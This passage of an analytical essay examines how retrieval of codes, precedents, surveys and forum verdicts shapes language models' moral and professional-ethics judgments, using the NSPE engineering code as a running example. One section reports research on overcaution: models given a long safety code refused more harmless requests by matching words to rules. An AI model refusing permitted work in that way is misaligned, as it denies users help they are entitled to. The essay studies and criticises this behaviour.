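Since every policy has an opposite, a model that ignored them all and always gave its own answer would score about 50%. GPT-3 came close to doing this. With no policy, GPT-4 consistently advised Monica not to give up first authorship, but it usually changed its answers when a policy required it. It scored 93.29%, so if half the policies favoured its default answers and it got all of those right, it followed 86.6% of the policies that opposed them (2 × 93.29 − 100).

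The researchers decided the correct answers themselves, and the best of five human annotators matched only 51 of the 72. Some policies also nearly determined the answer. GPT-4 scored 96% with the most specific policies and 88% with the most abstract ones, which are closer to the clauses of a professional code.

The models followed the policies they were given least closely in the dilemma about Rajesh, who eats meat. He can get a home near his work in an Indian village by deceiving his neighbours, or live farther away out of respect for their beliefs. One policy put compassion for the neighbours' cultural beliefs above justice, but GPT-4 still advised him to take the home. Across the five models, accuracy on this dilemma's virtue-based policies was 42%, compared with 76% to 88% on the other three dilemmas. Rao and colleagues see this as a bias towards Western individualism. One dilemma is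 weak evidence for that, but if they are right, changing the corpus will help least in communities whose values are furthest from the model's.

These models are old, and the newer evidence is indirect. The judgments of Anichkov and colleagues' model judge depended on the clause it received, but they tested this with an irrelevant clause rather than a rival one. None of the newer studies described so far gave a model two corpora that disagree about the same case.

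Rao and colleagues want the people who build or use an application, rather than the company that trains the model, to choose its moral stance. In their experiment, someone wrote each policy knowing the dilemma it would settle. With retrieval, a model may put confidentiality above safety without anyone having decided that it should, because the priority can result from which documents someone put in the store and which of them the search returned.

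### Do local sources produce local judgments?

The argument for retrieving local norms is that a model's training favours some cultures over others. Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, tested this by asking models the same questions with and without passages retrieved from a store of about 468,000 short texts on national cultures. Gemini 1.5 Flash could also use Google search.

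Gemini did best with web search on NormAd's etiquette stories and on factual questions about everyday life in ten countries. On questions about Ethiopia, its accuracy rose from 60.3% to 74.2%. The purpose-built store of texts helped less reliably, partly because it often returned a text about the right country but the wrong situation. It was also weighted toward the United States, the subject of about 19% of the entries in one of its sources and 25% in another.

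Web search also made Gemini more likely to stereotype. When asked to guess the nationality of someone described only as, for example, "a fighter", Gemini chose the stereotyped nationality significantly more often with search, although the correct response was that it was unsure. The store had a more obvious problem, since its designers had included 6,871 statements such as "One stereotype of Mexican is unintelligent". Similarity search ranks such a statement the same way whether the designers meant it as a warning or as information.

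Finally, nine people from each of the ten countries rated how culturally informed Gemini's stories were. Neither kind of retrieval made a significant difference (p = 0.827), although search sometimes led Gemini to summarise a topic instead of telling a story, which lowered its ratings. Local sources therefore improved answers to factual questions but did not clearly improve local people's ratings of the stories.

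*ValuesRAG* (Seo, Yuan and Bu, 2025) retrieves people's opinions instead of facts. Its corpus comes from the World Values Survey, which covered 97,221 people around the world between 2017 and 2022. A language model summarised each person's values from their answers. To predict how someone answered a different survey, the system finds respondents with a similar background, such as country, age, religion and social class. It then gives three of their summaries to the model, which must answer as that person. The table shows GPT-4o mini's accuracy on six regional surveys, in percent.

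| Survey region | No help | Description of the person | Description and three summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 55.7 | 57.4 | 60.2 |
| United States | 60.3 | 75.6 | 77.8 |
| China | 40.2 | 48.1 | 53.9 |
| India | 61.1 | 61.6 | 70.0 |
| Latin America | 42.0 | 47.4 | 50.3 |
| Africa | 39.2 | 55.6 | 59.5 |
| Average | 49.7 | 57.6 | 62.0 |

Retrieval brought the model closer to local respondents in every region, but describing the person contributed more to the average (7.9 points) than adding the summaries (4.3 points).

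The scores are also less impressive than they look. Seo and colleagues reduced every answer to "agree" or "disagree", so a program that always gave the more common answer to each question would be right at least half the time in every region, and probably more often, without a language model. ValuesRAG scores 0.3 points above 50% in Latin America and 3.9 points above it in China. Seo and colleagues did not compare ValuesRAG with this simple program.

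Predicting someone's opinion from their religion and class is also a kind of stereotyping, even when the prediction is right. Someone who disagrees with most people of their background will tend to get the majority's answer. That error is acceptable for a pollster but harder to defend in a system that advises that person on what to do.

### Whose values count as a community's?

Demographic groups within a culture can differ in their values almost as much as cultures differ from each other. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected values from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. On one questionnaire, the average difference was 0.306 between demographic groups within a culture and 0.354 between cultures. A hospital that wants its model to reflect Singaporean values therefore has to decide which groups of Singaporeans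 the model should represent.

The model may not be able to work this out reliably by itself. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1 to predict the most common answers of Singapore's demographic groups, and it was right only 57.4% of the time.

Yao and colleagues also asked participants separately for their own values and for the values they thought their community expected. The two sets of answers were similar but not the same. People may overestimate support for a highly visible norm, and shared beliefs about public opinion can lag behind what people actually think. Advice drawn from a corpus of perceived norms could therefore direct a young woman to follow a custom that most of her neighbours no longer care about, while advice drawn from a corpus of personal opinions may leave out what her family will expect.

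Questionnaires are also limited as a source of moral guidance because people's general values are a poor guide to how they rank values in particular situations. Yao and colleagues compared the two for each participant and found that the general answers predicted which of two values would come first about 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. People gave conformity more weight than independence on questions of law and rights, but much less on choices about their own lives. Summaries of survey answers, such as those in ValuesRAG, leave out this dependence on the situation, and they also go out of date. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026), which also uses the World Values Survey, treats doubts about whether the survey's values are current, sensitive to context and representative as problems for the whole field.

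### Norms written by another model

Since collecting norms from people is expensive, some developers have a language model write them. *Cultural Commonsense Knowledge for Intercultural Dialogues* (2024) describes using GPT-3.5 to generate a collection of statements about cultures, which was larger and of much better quality than collections extracted from existing texts. But nobody can trace a generated statement to its source, and OpenAI has not documented GPT-3.5's training data, so nobody knows which communities it may have missed. The same concern applies to the rules that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for the Scruples stories.

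Models asked to play members of a community also give a distorted picture of it. In the study by Yao and colleagues, the models' answers varied less than real people's and were closer to those of adults under 45 than to those of older adults. If a developer fills a corpus with such answers, retrieval may return a model's own assumptions to it as if they came from an outside source.

Even a corpus that starts from people's own words can misdescribe their norms. CultureBank, one of the sources in the Google-led study, contains descriptions of everyday practices drawn from TikTok and Reddit. One entry, about importing, growing and eating fruit in the UK, includes the claim that this "fruit-centric culture is widely regarded as a normative behavior". This error is harmless, but a similar one about how wives should treat their husbands would not be.

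### Which edition of the code?

Professional codes avoid several of these problems because they have named authors and a clear status. But members of the profession write and revise them.

The NSPE code once forbade engineers to compete for work on price, so an engineer who asked whether to submit a competitive bid would have received a clear no. NSPE argued that low bids would lead to poor and dangerous engineering, but in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected that defence and held that the ban violated antitrust law. According to a notice in the current code, a court order rescinded the old section 11(c) and all opinions and policy statements interpreting it. The code no longer prohibits competitive bidding, so an engineer who asked the same question today would be told that it is allowed.

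If a store still contains one of the rescinded opinions, a question about bidding will match it almost perfectly. Filtering by date is a crude fix, because many old opinions are still sound. The store needs a record of each text's current status, and someone has to keep that record up to date.

The ban also shows that a code can serve the people who wrote it. The ban protected engineers from price competition, and the clients who paid their fees had no vote on it. A model that retrieved the clause in 1975 would have described the profession's ethics accurately but given poor advice about what engineers owed the public.

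Codes also differ between countries. Under the American Medical Association's code, assisted suicide is incompatible with a doctor's role as a healer, while the Royal Dutch Medical Association accepts euthanasia under strict conditions. A hospital's choice between the two associations' guidance would largely determine the advice its model gives a dying patient's doctor. Local law limits that choice, but a general-purpose assistant used in many countries has no single legal system to follow.

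### When the precedent was wrong

Past decisions are harder to revise than a code, because each one remains in the record after opinion has changed. For example, the European Court of Human Rights held in 1986, 1990 and 1998 that the United Kingdom did not violate the right to private life by refusing to legally recognise transgender people's change of sex. In *Christine Goodwin v. United Kingdom* (2002) and a second case decided the same day, it held that this refusal did violate the right.

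Suppose someone had then applied Chen and Zhang's case law grounding to a sixth case, with these five judgments as the accepted precedents. The old answer would have won the vote by three to two, despite the Court's change of mind. If the method had then stored its own verdict as a new precedent, the majority would have grown to four to two, and it would have kept growing with every case.

Courts avoid this through overruling, in which a court with the authority to do so declares that an earlier decision is no longer law. From 1898, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered itself bound by its own past decisions, which left Parliament to correct any mistakes. In 1966 its judges announced that they would depart from an earlier decision when it seemed right to do so. Legal databases flag overruled cases so that lawyers don't rely on them by accident.

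A retrieval system can easily copy the flag by marking whether each stored case still stands and leaving out of its searches those that do not. Deciding who may change a flag is harder. Judges who overrule a case publish their reasons and usually hear arguments from both sides, whereas a corpus manager can remove an unwelcome precedent in seconds without telling anyone. Courts also overrule sparingly because people plan their lives around settled decisions. If the store changed every week, the same engineer would get different advice in March and April.

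### Whose votes does a forum verdict count?

No higher authority reviews the verdicts on r/AmItheAsshole. Reddit does not reveal who votes, so the population behind the verdicts is unknown. *Morality in The Mundane* studied 51,803 posts from the forum and found that about 90% of the posters who gave their gender were women, but the voters could be quite different from the people they judge. The study also cites earlier work that found the forum blamed young and male posters more often.

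If that pattern reflects bias, retrieving old verdicts will pass it on. A young man's post will tend to match posts by other young men, and the verdicts on those posts will influence the verdict on his. Another possible explanation is that young men who post there behave worse on average. We can't tell from the verdicts alone which explanation is right.

The verdict also depends on how researchers derive it from the votes. According to *Morality in The Mundane*, the forum adopts the verdict in the comment with the most upvotes, whereas the Scruples researchers took the most common answer. If 30 commenters blame the poster and 20 do not, but the comment with the most upvotes is one of the 20, the forum clears the poster, while a dataset built by counting answers labels the poster as at fault.

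Researchers then decide which posts and comments to keep. The study kept only comments that scored above 100 and came from users whose judgments had previously won threads. That left 120,760 of the roughly 3.7 million comments on the selected posts, or 3.3%. These rules suit the study's purpose, which was to find well-regarded comments. A moral corpus built this way would contain the opinions of people the forum already tends to agree with, and very little from those it voted down.

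### How cutting and counting change the answer

Two systems built from the same documents can still disagree. If software splits texts after a fixed number of words, the exception in clause II.1.c can end up in a separate passage, and the model might then receive the duty of silence without it. The number of passages retrieved, k, also matters. In the earlier toy search, raising k to three would have added the clause about notifying the authorities.

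When a system counts past decisions, it also exaggerates whatever majority exists in the record. Suppose a community has decided a certain kind of case both ways, with a share $p$ of decisions favouring the more common answer. The system retrieves 15 such cases, in effect at random, and follows the majority. The chance that it gives the more common answer is

$$P=\sum_{i=8}^{15}\binom{15}{i}p^{i}(1-p)^{15-i}$$

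This adds up the probabilities of finding 8, 9 and so on up to 15 cases on that side.

| Share of past decisions | Chance that the system agrees with them |
|---|---|
| 55% | 65% |
| 60% | 79% |
| 70% | 95% |
| 80% | over 99% |

A community that splits 70 to 30 therefore gets a system whose verdicts match the larger group's view 19 times out of 20. An operator would want this if the minority decisions were careless mistakes, but if they came from a reasonable group with different values, the system leaves that group's views out of nearly all its verdicts. Showing the model the split and letting it report the disagreement would avoid this problem, but the system would then not give a clear verdict.

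### Can people challenge the choice?

A defender of retrieval can accept all of this but reply that somebody's values influence every model's verdict. Without retrieval, those values come mostly from the company that trained the model, which makes one set of choices for all its users. Retrieval at least puts part of the choice in documents that people can read and challenge, which they can't do with billions of numerical weights. If tenants saw the owner's corpus, they could point out that clause II.1.a is missing and demand that he add it.

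Critics can reply that users see the citations but not the corpus. The engineer who receives an accurate quotation from the NSPE code has some reason to trust the answer. Checking the quotation will confirm that it is genuine but won't reveal the omitted clause that makes the answer wrong. He might have been more suspicious of an uncited opinion from a chatbot. Researchers could test whether citations have this effect by giving engineers the same bad advice with and without a genuine citation, and counting how many look up the rest of the code.

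The defence is therefore only as good as people's access to the texts. An operator could publish the full list of texts with their editions, show which passages were nearly selected, and give outsiders a way to object. Professional bodies already do some of this with their codes. A private company has less reason to, particularly when the people at risk are not its customers. The tenants, for example, would never use the owner's assistant and may not know it exists.

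## What happens when a retrieved rule does not fit the case?

The owner of the apartment building deliberately kept clause II.1.a out of his assistant's corpus. Even if the corpus is complete and no one interferes with the search, the engineer can get the same bad advice. The search may return a passage that resembles his case but should not decide it (a misfit), or it may miss the passage he needs. Four failures could occur in the apartment building case.

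| Failure | In the apartment building |
|---|---|
| The search returns the wrong rule or precedent | Case 82-2, the house inspection, ranks first, although nobody in it was in danger |
| The right rule has an exception that the model misses | Clause II.1.c arrives without the clause that triggers its exception |
| Two rules conflict and the search returns one | The model reads about confidentiality but not about public safety |
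| No rule covers the case | The engineer learns that the owner plans to lock out a tenant who is behind with the rent, and the code has no clause on evictions |

### A likeness that misleads

In Case 89-7, the real counterpart of the apartment example, the Board of Ethical Review held that the engineer was wrong not to report the violations. NSPE's text of the opinion shows that the Board also distinguished the misleading precedent, Case 82-2, but the difference it identified was a reason to stay silent. Clause III.4, on clients' confidential information, applied because the owner of the apartment building had confided in his engineer, whereas the house buyer in Case 82-2 had told his engineer nothing in confidence.

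A model that identified this difference and only set Case 82-2 aside would still have advised the engineer to keep quiet. The Board reached its verdict by then asking whether another part of the code released him from the obligation to keep quiet.

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy offers a general explanation of why similarities between cases can mislead. In *Moral Reasons* (1993), he argues that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may be irrelevant in another, or even count against the act. If you borrow a book from someone, you normally have a reason to return it to them. But if you then learn that they stole it from a library, Dancy thinks you have no reason to return it to them at all. His wider view, particularism, is that sound moral judgment doesn't depend on general principles.

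In an ordinary inspection, a client's request for secrecy is a reason to say nothing. Here the owner wants secrecy so that he can sell a building with a hidden danger, and a particularist could argue that his request gives the engineer no reason to stay silent. The Board still treated confidentiality as "a significant ethical obligation" but gave safety precedence.

If Dancy is right, a search that scores passages one at a time can't reliably find the relevant ones, because what a passage contributes depends on the rest of the case. Retrieving more passages gives the judging model more material, but the model still has to work out how each one bears on the case. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge reply in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that a feature's moral significance can vary with context even if principles exist, since a principle can include the conditions under which it holds. "Return what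 you borrow, unless the lender had no right to it" covers the stolen book. On their view, retrieval could work well if the corpus stored each rule with its conditions.

### An exception from elsewhere in the code

The engineers' code doesn't keep rules and their exceptions together. Clause III.4 has no exception, and the exception in clause II.1.c only refers the reader to the law and the rest of the code.

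Henry Richardson's *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems* (1990) describes how to write the missing exception. Richardson thought people can rarely deduce an answer from a general norm, and that weighing norms by intuition gives others little reason to accept the result. He proposed narrowing the norm by adding clauses about who, what, when or why. Following the narrower norm must still be a way of following the original, and the additions must be relevant to it. For example, "Keep a client's confidences" could be narrowed by adding "when they endanger nobody", but not by adding "on weekdays", because the day of the week has nothing to do with why confidences matter. If several narrower norms meet these conditions, Richardson would choose the one that fits best with everything else a person accepts on reflection.

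For a retrieval system, this suggests attaching exceptions to rules in advance. After Case 89-7, an editor could have added a note to clause III.4 making an exception when a client refuses to repair something that could injure people. The search would then return the rule and its exception together. A model that tries to write the exception from only the top k passages is in a worse position, because Richardson's test for choosing between narrower norms requires considering the whole set of norms.

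Such notes also need continual revision. In a later NSPE opinion, *Public Health and Safety*, a client planned to deal with fire code violations when funding became available. The note would not have settled this case, because the client had neither refused the repairs nor made them. The Board again used Case 89-7 as a precedent, and a system could do the same if the note linked to the opinion behind it.

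### One duty without its rival

The British philosopher W. D. Ross gave the classic account of conflicting duties in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He listed several prima facie duties, including keeping promises, making up for past wrongs and doing good to others. Each counts for or against an act, but what someone must do in a particular case depends on the balance of all of them, and Ross offered no formula for finding it. He thought he would be justified in missing a trivial appointment with a friend to prevent a serious accident, but he didn't think a slightly better outcome was enough to justify breaking a promise.

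If the search returns only the clauses on confidentiality, the model has only one prima facie duty to work with and may treat it as the final answer. It can then quote the clause correctly and still reach the wrong judgment, and the error is hard to see from the retrieved passages alone because they don't conflict with each other.

A search is less likely to find two relevant rules than one. Han and colleagues' method ranked the correct rule in the top ten for 65.5% of their forum stories. If a story needed two rules and the search found each independently at that rate, it would find both for only 43% of stories (0.655 × 0.655 ≈ 0.43). The figure could be lower still for opposing rules. An engineer worried about breaking a promise will describe his problem in terms of promises, so similarity search will tend to rank texts about promises above texts about the opposing rule.

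Ross also thought that an outweighed duty still has some force. Someone who breaks a promise for good reason should feel some regret and owes it to the other person to make up for it. For the engineer, this could mean warning the owner before going to the authorities and disclosing no more than their inspectors need. A model given only the safety clause might reach the right verdict but omit these steps, so the outweighed rule is worth retrieving too.

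Retrieving every relevant clause doesn't always resolve a conflict. *Moral Reasoning Beyond Professional Codes*, by Champney, Ardoline and Goldgaber, presents a teaching module in which engineers are building a hospital abroad when a new government bans women from most jobs. The team can leave in protest, defy the ban and carry on, or comply and remove the women from the project.

| Option | Clauses in favour | Clauses against |
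|---|---|---|
| Leave | III.1.f (fair treatment) | None listed |
| Defy the ban | I.1 (public safety, health and welfare) | I.6 (lawful conduct) |
| Comply | I.1 | III.1.f and I.6 |

More clauses favour leaving, but the community would then get a worse hospital, or possibly none. Champney and colleagues ask students what they would appeal to outside the code.

### Beyond the reach of the rules

No rule was written for the case of the tenant who faces a lockout. Section I.1 of the code requires engineers to hold the public's safety, health and welfare paramount. Faulty wiring in an occupied building clearly falls under that rule, but it is unclear whether one tenant's home counts as public welfare.

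The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the term "open texture" for the way a rule can be clear in ordinary cases but uncertain in others. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he considers a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart argued that better drafting can't remove this uncertainty, because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't settled what they want in cases they never imagined. The people who banned vehicles had not decided whether quiet matters more than children's play, so in Hart's view a judge has to make that choice. Ronald Dworkin disagreed, because he believed that legal principles usually determine a right answer even when no rule settles the case.

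A top-k search returns k passages even if none of them fits. For the lockout, it might return section I.1, a clause on loyalty to clients and an opinion about an unsafe building. Requiring a minimum score is a weak safeguard, because the misleading precedent scored highest in the toy search at the start. On Hart's view, a model that answers from these passages has made a new rule, but its citations can make the verdict look as if it came from the code.

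In *Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, Linna and Linna (2025) similarly argue that better retrieval can't settle what terms such as "reasonable" and "fair" mean, because no reference text exists for every context. They also point out that judges must decide a case even when the law is unclear, whereas scholars may leave the question open. Like a scholar, an adviser on professional ethics is free to say that the code doesn't settle the lockout.

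In NSPE's *Duty To Report Violation*, an engineer had sent a state licensing board an anonymous letter. The NSPE Board acknowledged that its earlier opinions on reporting had not dealt with these circumstances, then began its discussion with Case 89-7, so readers could see that it was extending a precedent. A model could do the same by stating which facts its closest precedent lacks.

### A long code or a short one with cases

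A developer might respond to gaps in the rules by writing more rules. Jin, Wu and colleagues tested this approach with safety rules for chatbots in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (January 2026). They gave a model no guidance, a long safety code covering twelve categories of harm, or a short code with illustrative cases. With either code, the model had to analyse the request before answering.

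The table gives harmfulness scores on 313 direct requests for harmful help. A higher score means the answer is more useful to someone with bad intentions.

| Model | No guidance | Long code | Short code with cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.64 | 2.28 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 1.20 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Deepthought-8B | 7.02 | 1.20 | 0.24 |

The short code with cases had the lowest score for every model. The long code helped two models but made LLaMA-3-8B worse, though all the scores are low and based on small counts. LLaMA-3-8B complied with about two requests without guidance, eight with the long code, and one with the short code and cases. Deepthought-8B, which complied with about 19 requests without guidance, improved most clearly.

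On harmless requests, the long code made all three models significantly less helpful. Jin and colleagues suggest that the code led the models to match words to rules. For instance, a model might associate "eliminate" with violence in a question about how to "eliminate jobs at my company." Such matching could also explain why models answer some harmful requests, since a model that checks a request against a list may miss a harm that isn't on it.

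The paper illustrates the problem with an instructor who wants students to attack a simple website that the class hosts itself. A model with a rule against helping with any cyberattack would probably refuse. A better answer would depend on whether the instructor controls the target and how easily someone could reuse the code against a real system. The paper's test did not include this example.

The long code contained an exception for educational discussion of harmful activities. When someone asked about the methods of professional killers, LLaMA-3-8B judged that the request broke no rule and said it would give an "informative and educational" answer. It seems to have applied the exception to a case it didn't fit. With the short code, the same model refused, which Jin and colleagues present as correct reasoning. But its printed analysis ends with a decision to give an informative answer,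 which contradicts the refusal.

The experiment also changed both the length of the code and the presence of cases at the same time. A condition with the short code alone would show whether the cases added anything. All three models are from 2024, and two have only eight billion parameters. A current model might handle a long code much better.

Jin and colleagues then trained the two smaller models on 500 worked examples of safety reasoning. Examples produced with the short code and cases led to lower harmfulness scores than examples produced with detailed codes (0.32 against 0.87 for LLaMA-3-8B, and 0.32 against 2.12 for Deepthought-8B), but they still made both models refuse slightly more of 250 harmless requests. With a version that used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, LLaMA-3-8B answered 89.1% of the harmless requests, up from 88.0% before training, and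 Deepthought-8B answered 91.2%, up from 88.8%. These gains are only about three and six requests, so the main result is that the models became safer without refusing more often.

### Do models recognise exceptions?

*When to Make Exceptions* (Zhijing Jin et al., 2022) introduced MoralExceptQA, an early test of whether language models can judge when someone may break a rule in an unusual situation. Its cases were inspired by studies in moral psychology. A prompt that led the model through steps based on human reasoning beat seven existing language models by 6.2% on F1. Those models are long out of date, so the result is a poor guide to current ones.

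In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (March 2026), Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, on a dataset called Contextual MoralChoice. It has 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a common moral rule, such as "Do not kill". They changed the description of each dilemma in up to three ways but kept the available actions and basic outcomes the same. One version spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced strangers with family or friends.

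They measured the change in the probability $p$ that a model chooses the action that breaks the rule:

$$\text{shift}=p(\text{changed version})-p(\text{original})$$

Each model answered each version 60 times. A model that broke the rule in 12 of 60 answers to the original (20%) and 18 of 60 to the changed version (30%) would have shifted by 10 percentage points. Most shifts were between 5 and 15 points, nearly always towards breaking the rule. In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually kept to the rule, but the models that kept to it most firmly shifted about as much as the others.

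A survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios found shifts of similar size but in a different order. People's answers shifted most when the victims were close to them (12.2 points), then when the suffering was vivid (10.5), then when the benefits were explicit (8.3). Most models shifted most when the benefits were explicit. Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas didn't always agree with them on what should change the answer.

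Sauter and Schirmer do not treat every shift as an improvement, and in professional advice some would plainly be mistakes. If the engineer's sister lived in the building, the danger to the tenants and the wording of the code would not change. A model that became more willing to break confidentiality because of her would be responding to something the code gives no weight. The study involved no retrieved rules, so it's unclear whether including a clause from the code in the prompt would reduce such shifts. Sauter and Schirmer were able to reduce them in one small model by altering its internal activations, which lowered its scores on general tests by one to three points. Instructions in the prompt also had an effect, but were harder to adjust.

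Another approach is to learn from people which circumstances change a verdict. In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) built a system called COMETH to do this. They wrote 300 scenarios, 50 for each of six actions such as stealing or performing euthanasia, and asked 101 people to blame, support or remain neutral about the person in each one.

COMETH groups scenarios that share an action and received similar ratings. To decide whether a scenario belongs in an existing group, it calculates a measure of difference called the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

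$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{r}P(r)\ln\frac{P(r)}{Q(r)}$$

$P(r)$ is the share of people who gave answer $r$ to the scenario, and $Q(r)$ is the share for the group. The result is zero if the two sets of shares are identical. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger walking towards his barn late at night.

| Answer | Farmer scenario | Closest group |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | 17.6% | 8.1% |
| Neutral | 23.5% | 33.2% |
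| Support | 58.8% | 58.7% |

The divergence is about 0.06, below COMETH's limit of 0.12, so the farmer scenario joins the group. A language model then lists circumstances that the scenarios in each group tend to share, such as an armed attacker, and COMETH learns how much weight to give them. For a new scenario, COMETH uses these circumstances to choose a group and predicts that group's most common answer.

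COMETH matched the majority answer about 60% of the time, compared with 30% for the same three language models when Morlat and colleagues prompted them directly. Random guessing among the three possible answers would be right a third of the time, so the directly prompted models did no better than chance. Their results also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Morlat and colleagues mention a range of 0.41 to 0.64 for Llama-3.1-8B, and if these are overall scores, its best prompt did as well as COMETH. COMETH also had people's ratings of similar scenarios to learn from, unlike the directly prompted models.

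The method is still interesting for exceptions, because its weights show which facts, such as explicit consent in euthanasia, move people from blaming an action to supporting it. A profession could collect ratings of many variations on breaking a client's confidence and learn when its members find it acceptable. But it would need a new set of ratings for every action, and COMETH did worse on contested actions such as stealing and illegal protest.

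### Checking before deciding

One remedy is to have the model check whether each retrieved text applies before using it. Chen and Zhang built this check into case law grounding but reported no statistical test of the check's effect. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) used a separate model to filter out irrelevant passages retrieved for factual questions. The filter stopped these passages from lowering accuracy but also removed some relevant ones.

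Moral rules carry the same risk. In Case 89-7, a strict check could reject clause II.1.a, which the Board relied on, because the client had not overruled a judgment that the engineer was qualified to make. A better check would cover the purpose of the clause as well as its wording.

To distinguish two cases, the model must name the difference between them and explain why it matters. An operator could test the explanation by changing that fact. If the model says that Case 82-2 doesn't apply because nobody was in danger, it should give a different verdict on a version of Case 82-2 in which the house has a dangerous defect. MoralExceptQA offers some indirect evidence that guided reasoning helps with exceptions, but it did not involve precedents.

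To find exceptions and opposing rules, the system could search twice, once for reasons to keep silent and once for reasons to speak. The second search would probably find clause II.1.a, because the query would mention danger and the authorities. Following links between clauses could find exceptions and opposing rules more reliably. Engel and colleagues' graph retrieval followed such links and brought verdicts closer to the Court's on average, but they did not measure whether it found more exceptions. Searching for opposing rules also has a drawback in easy cases. An engineer who secretly takes outside work has broken the code, but the search will still return something that seems to excuse him.

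Letting a model answer that no rule applies would help with gaps such as the lockout, but models don't always use that option well. On NormAd's etiquette stories, they fell well short of people when they could also answer that a custom was irrelevant. In *Sufficient Context* (2024), a study of factual questions, Joren, Zhang and colleagues found that strong models of the time, including GPT-4o, often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when the retrieved text was inadequate. Newer models may do better, and a fair test would also count how often they decline when a rule does apply. Han and colleagues' independent rules would suit such a test, since they lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy when it received them one at a time.

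The last option is to refer doubtful cases to a person. Suppose a system would decide 80 of 100 cases correctly on its own, but refers the 30 it finds most doubtful, including 12 of the 20 it would get wrong. It would then be right in 62 of the remaining 70, or 89%. People would have to decide 30 cases, including 18 that the system would have got right.

Referral depends on the system being able to identify doubtful cases. Linna and Linna discuss using the probabilities a model assigns to its own words, but warn that this works less well for long answers and that models are often overconfident. Disagreement among people may be a better signal. Only about 59% of those who judged the farmer supported him, and Morlat and colleagues accept that abstaining would suit such cases better than predicting the majority view. None of these studies measured whether referral led to better decisions.

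It also matters who receives the question. In NSPE's Case 90-5, the engineer took his findings to the owner's attorney, who told him to keep quiet. An assistant that refers the engineer's question to the owner's attorney would probably get the same reply, so it should refer the question to someone who doesn't work for the client.
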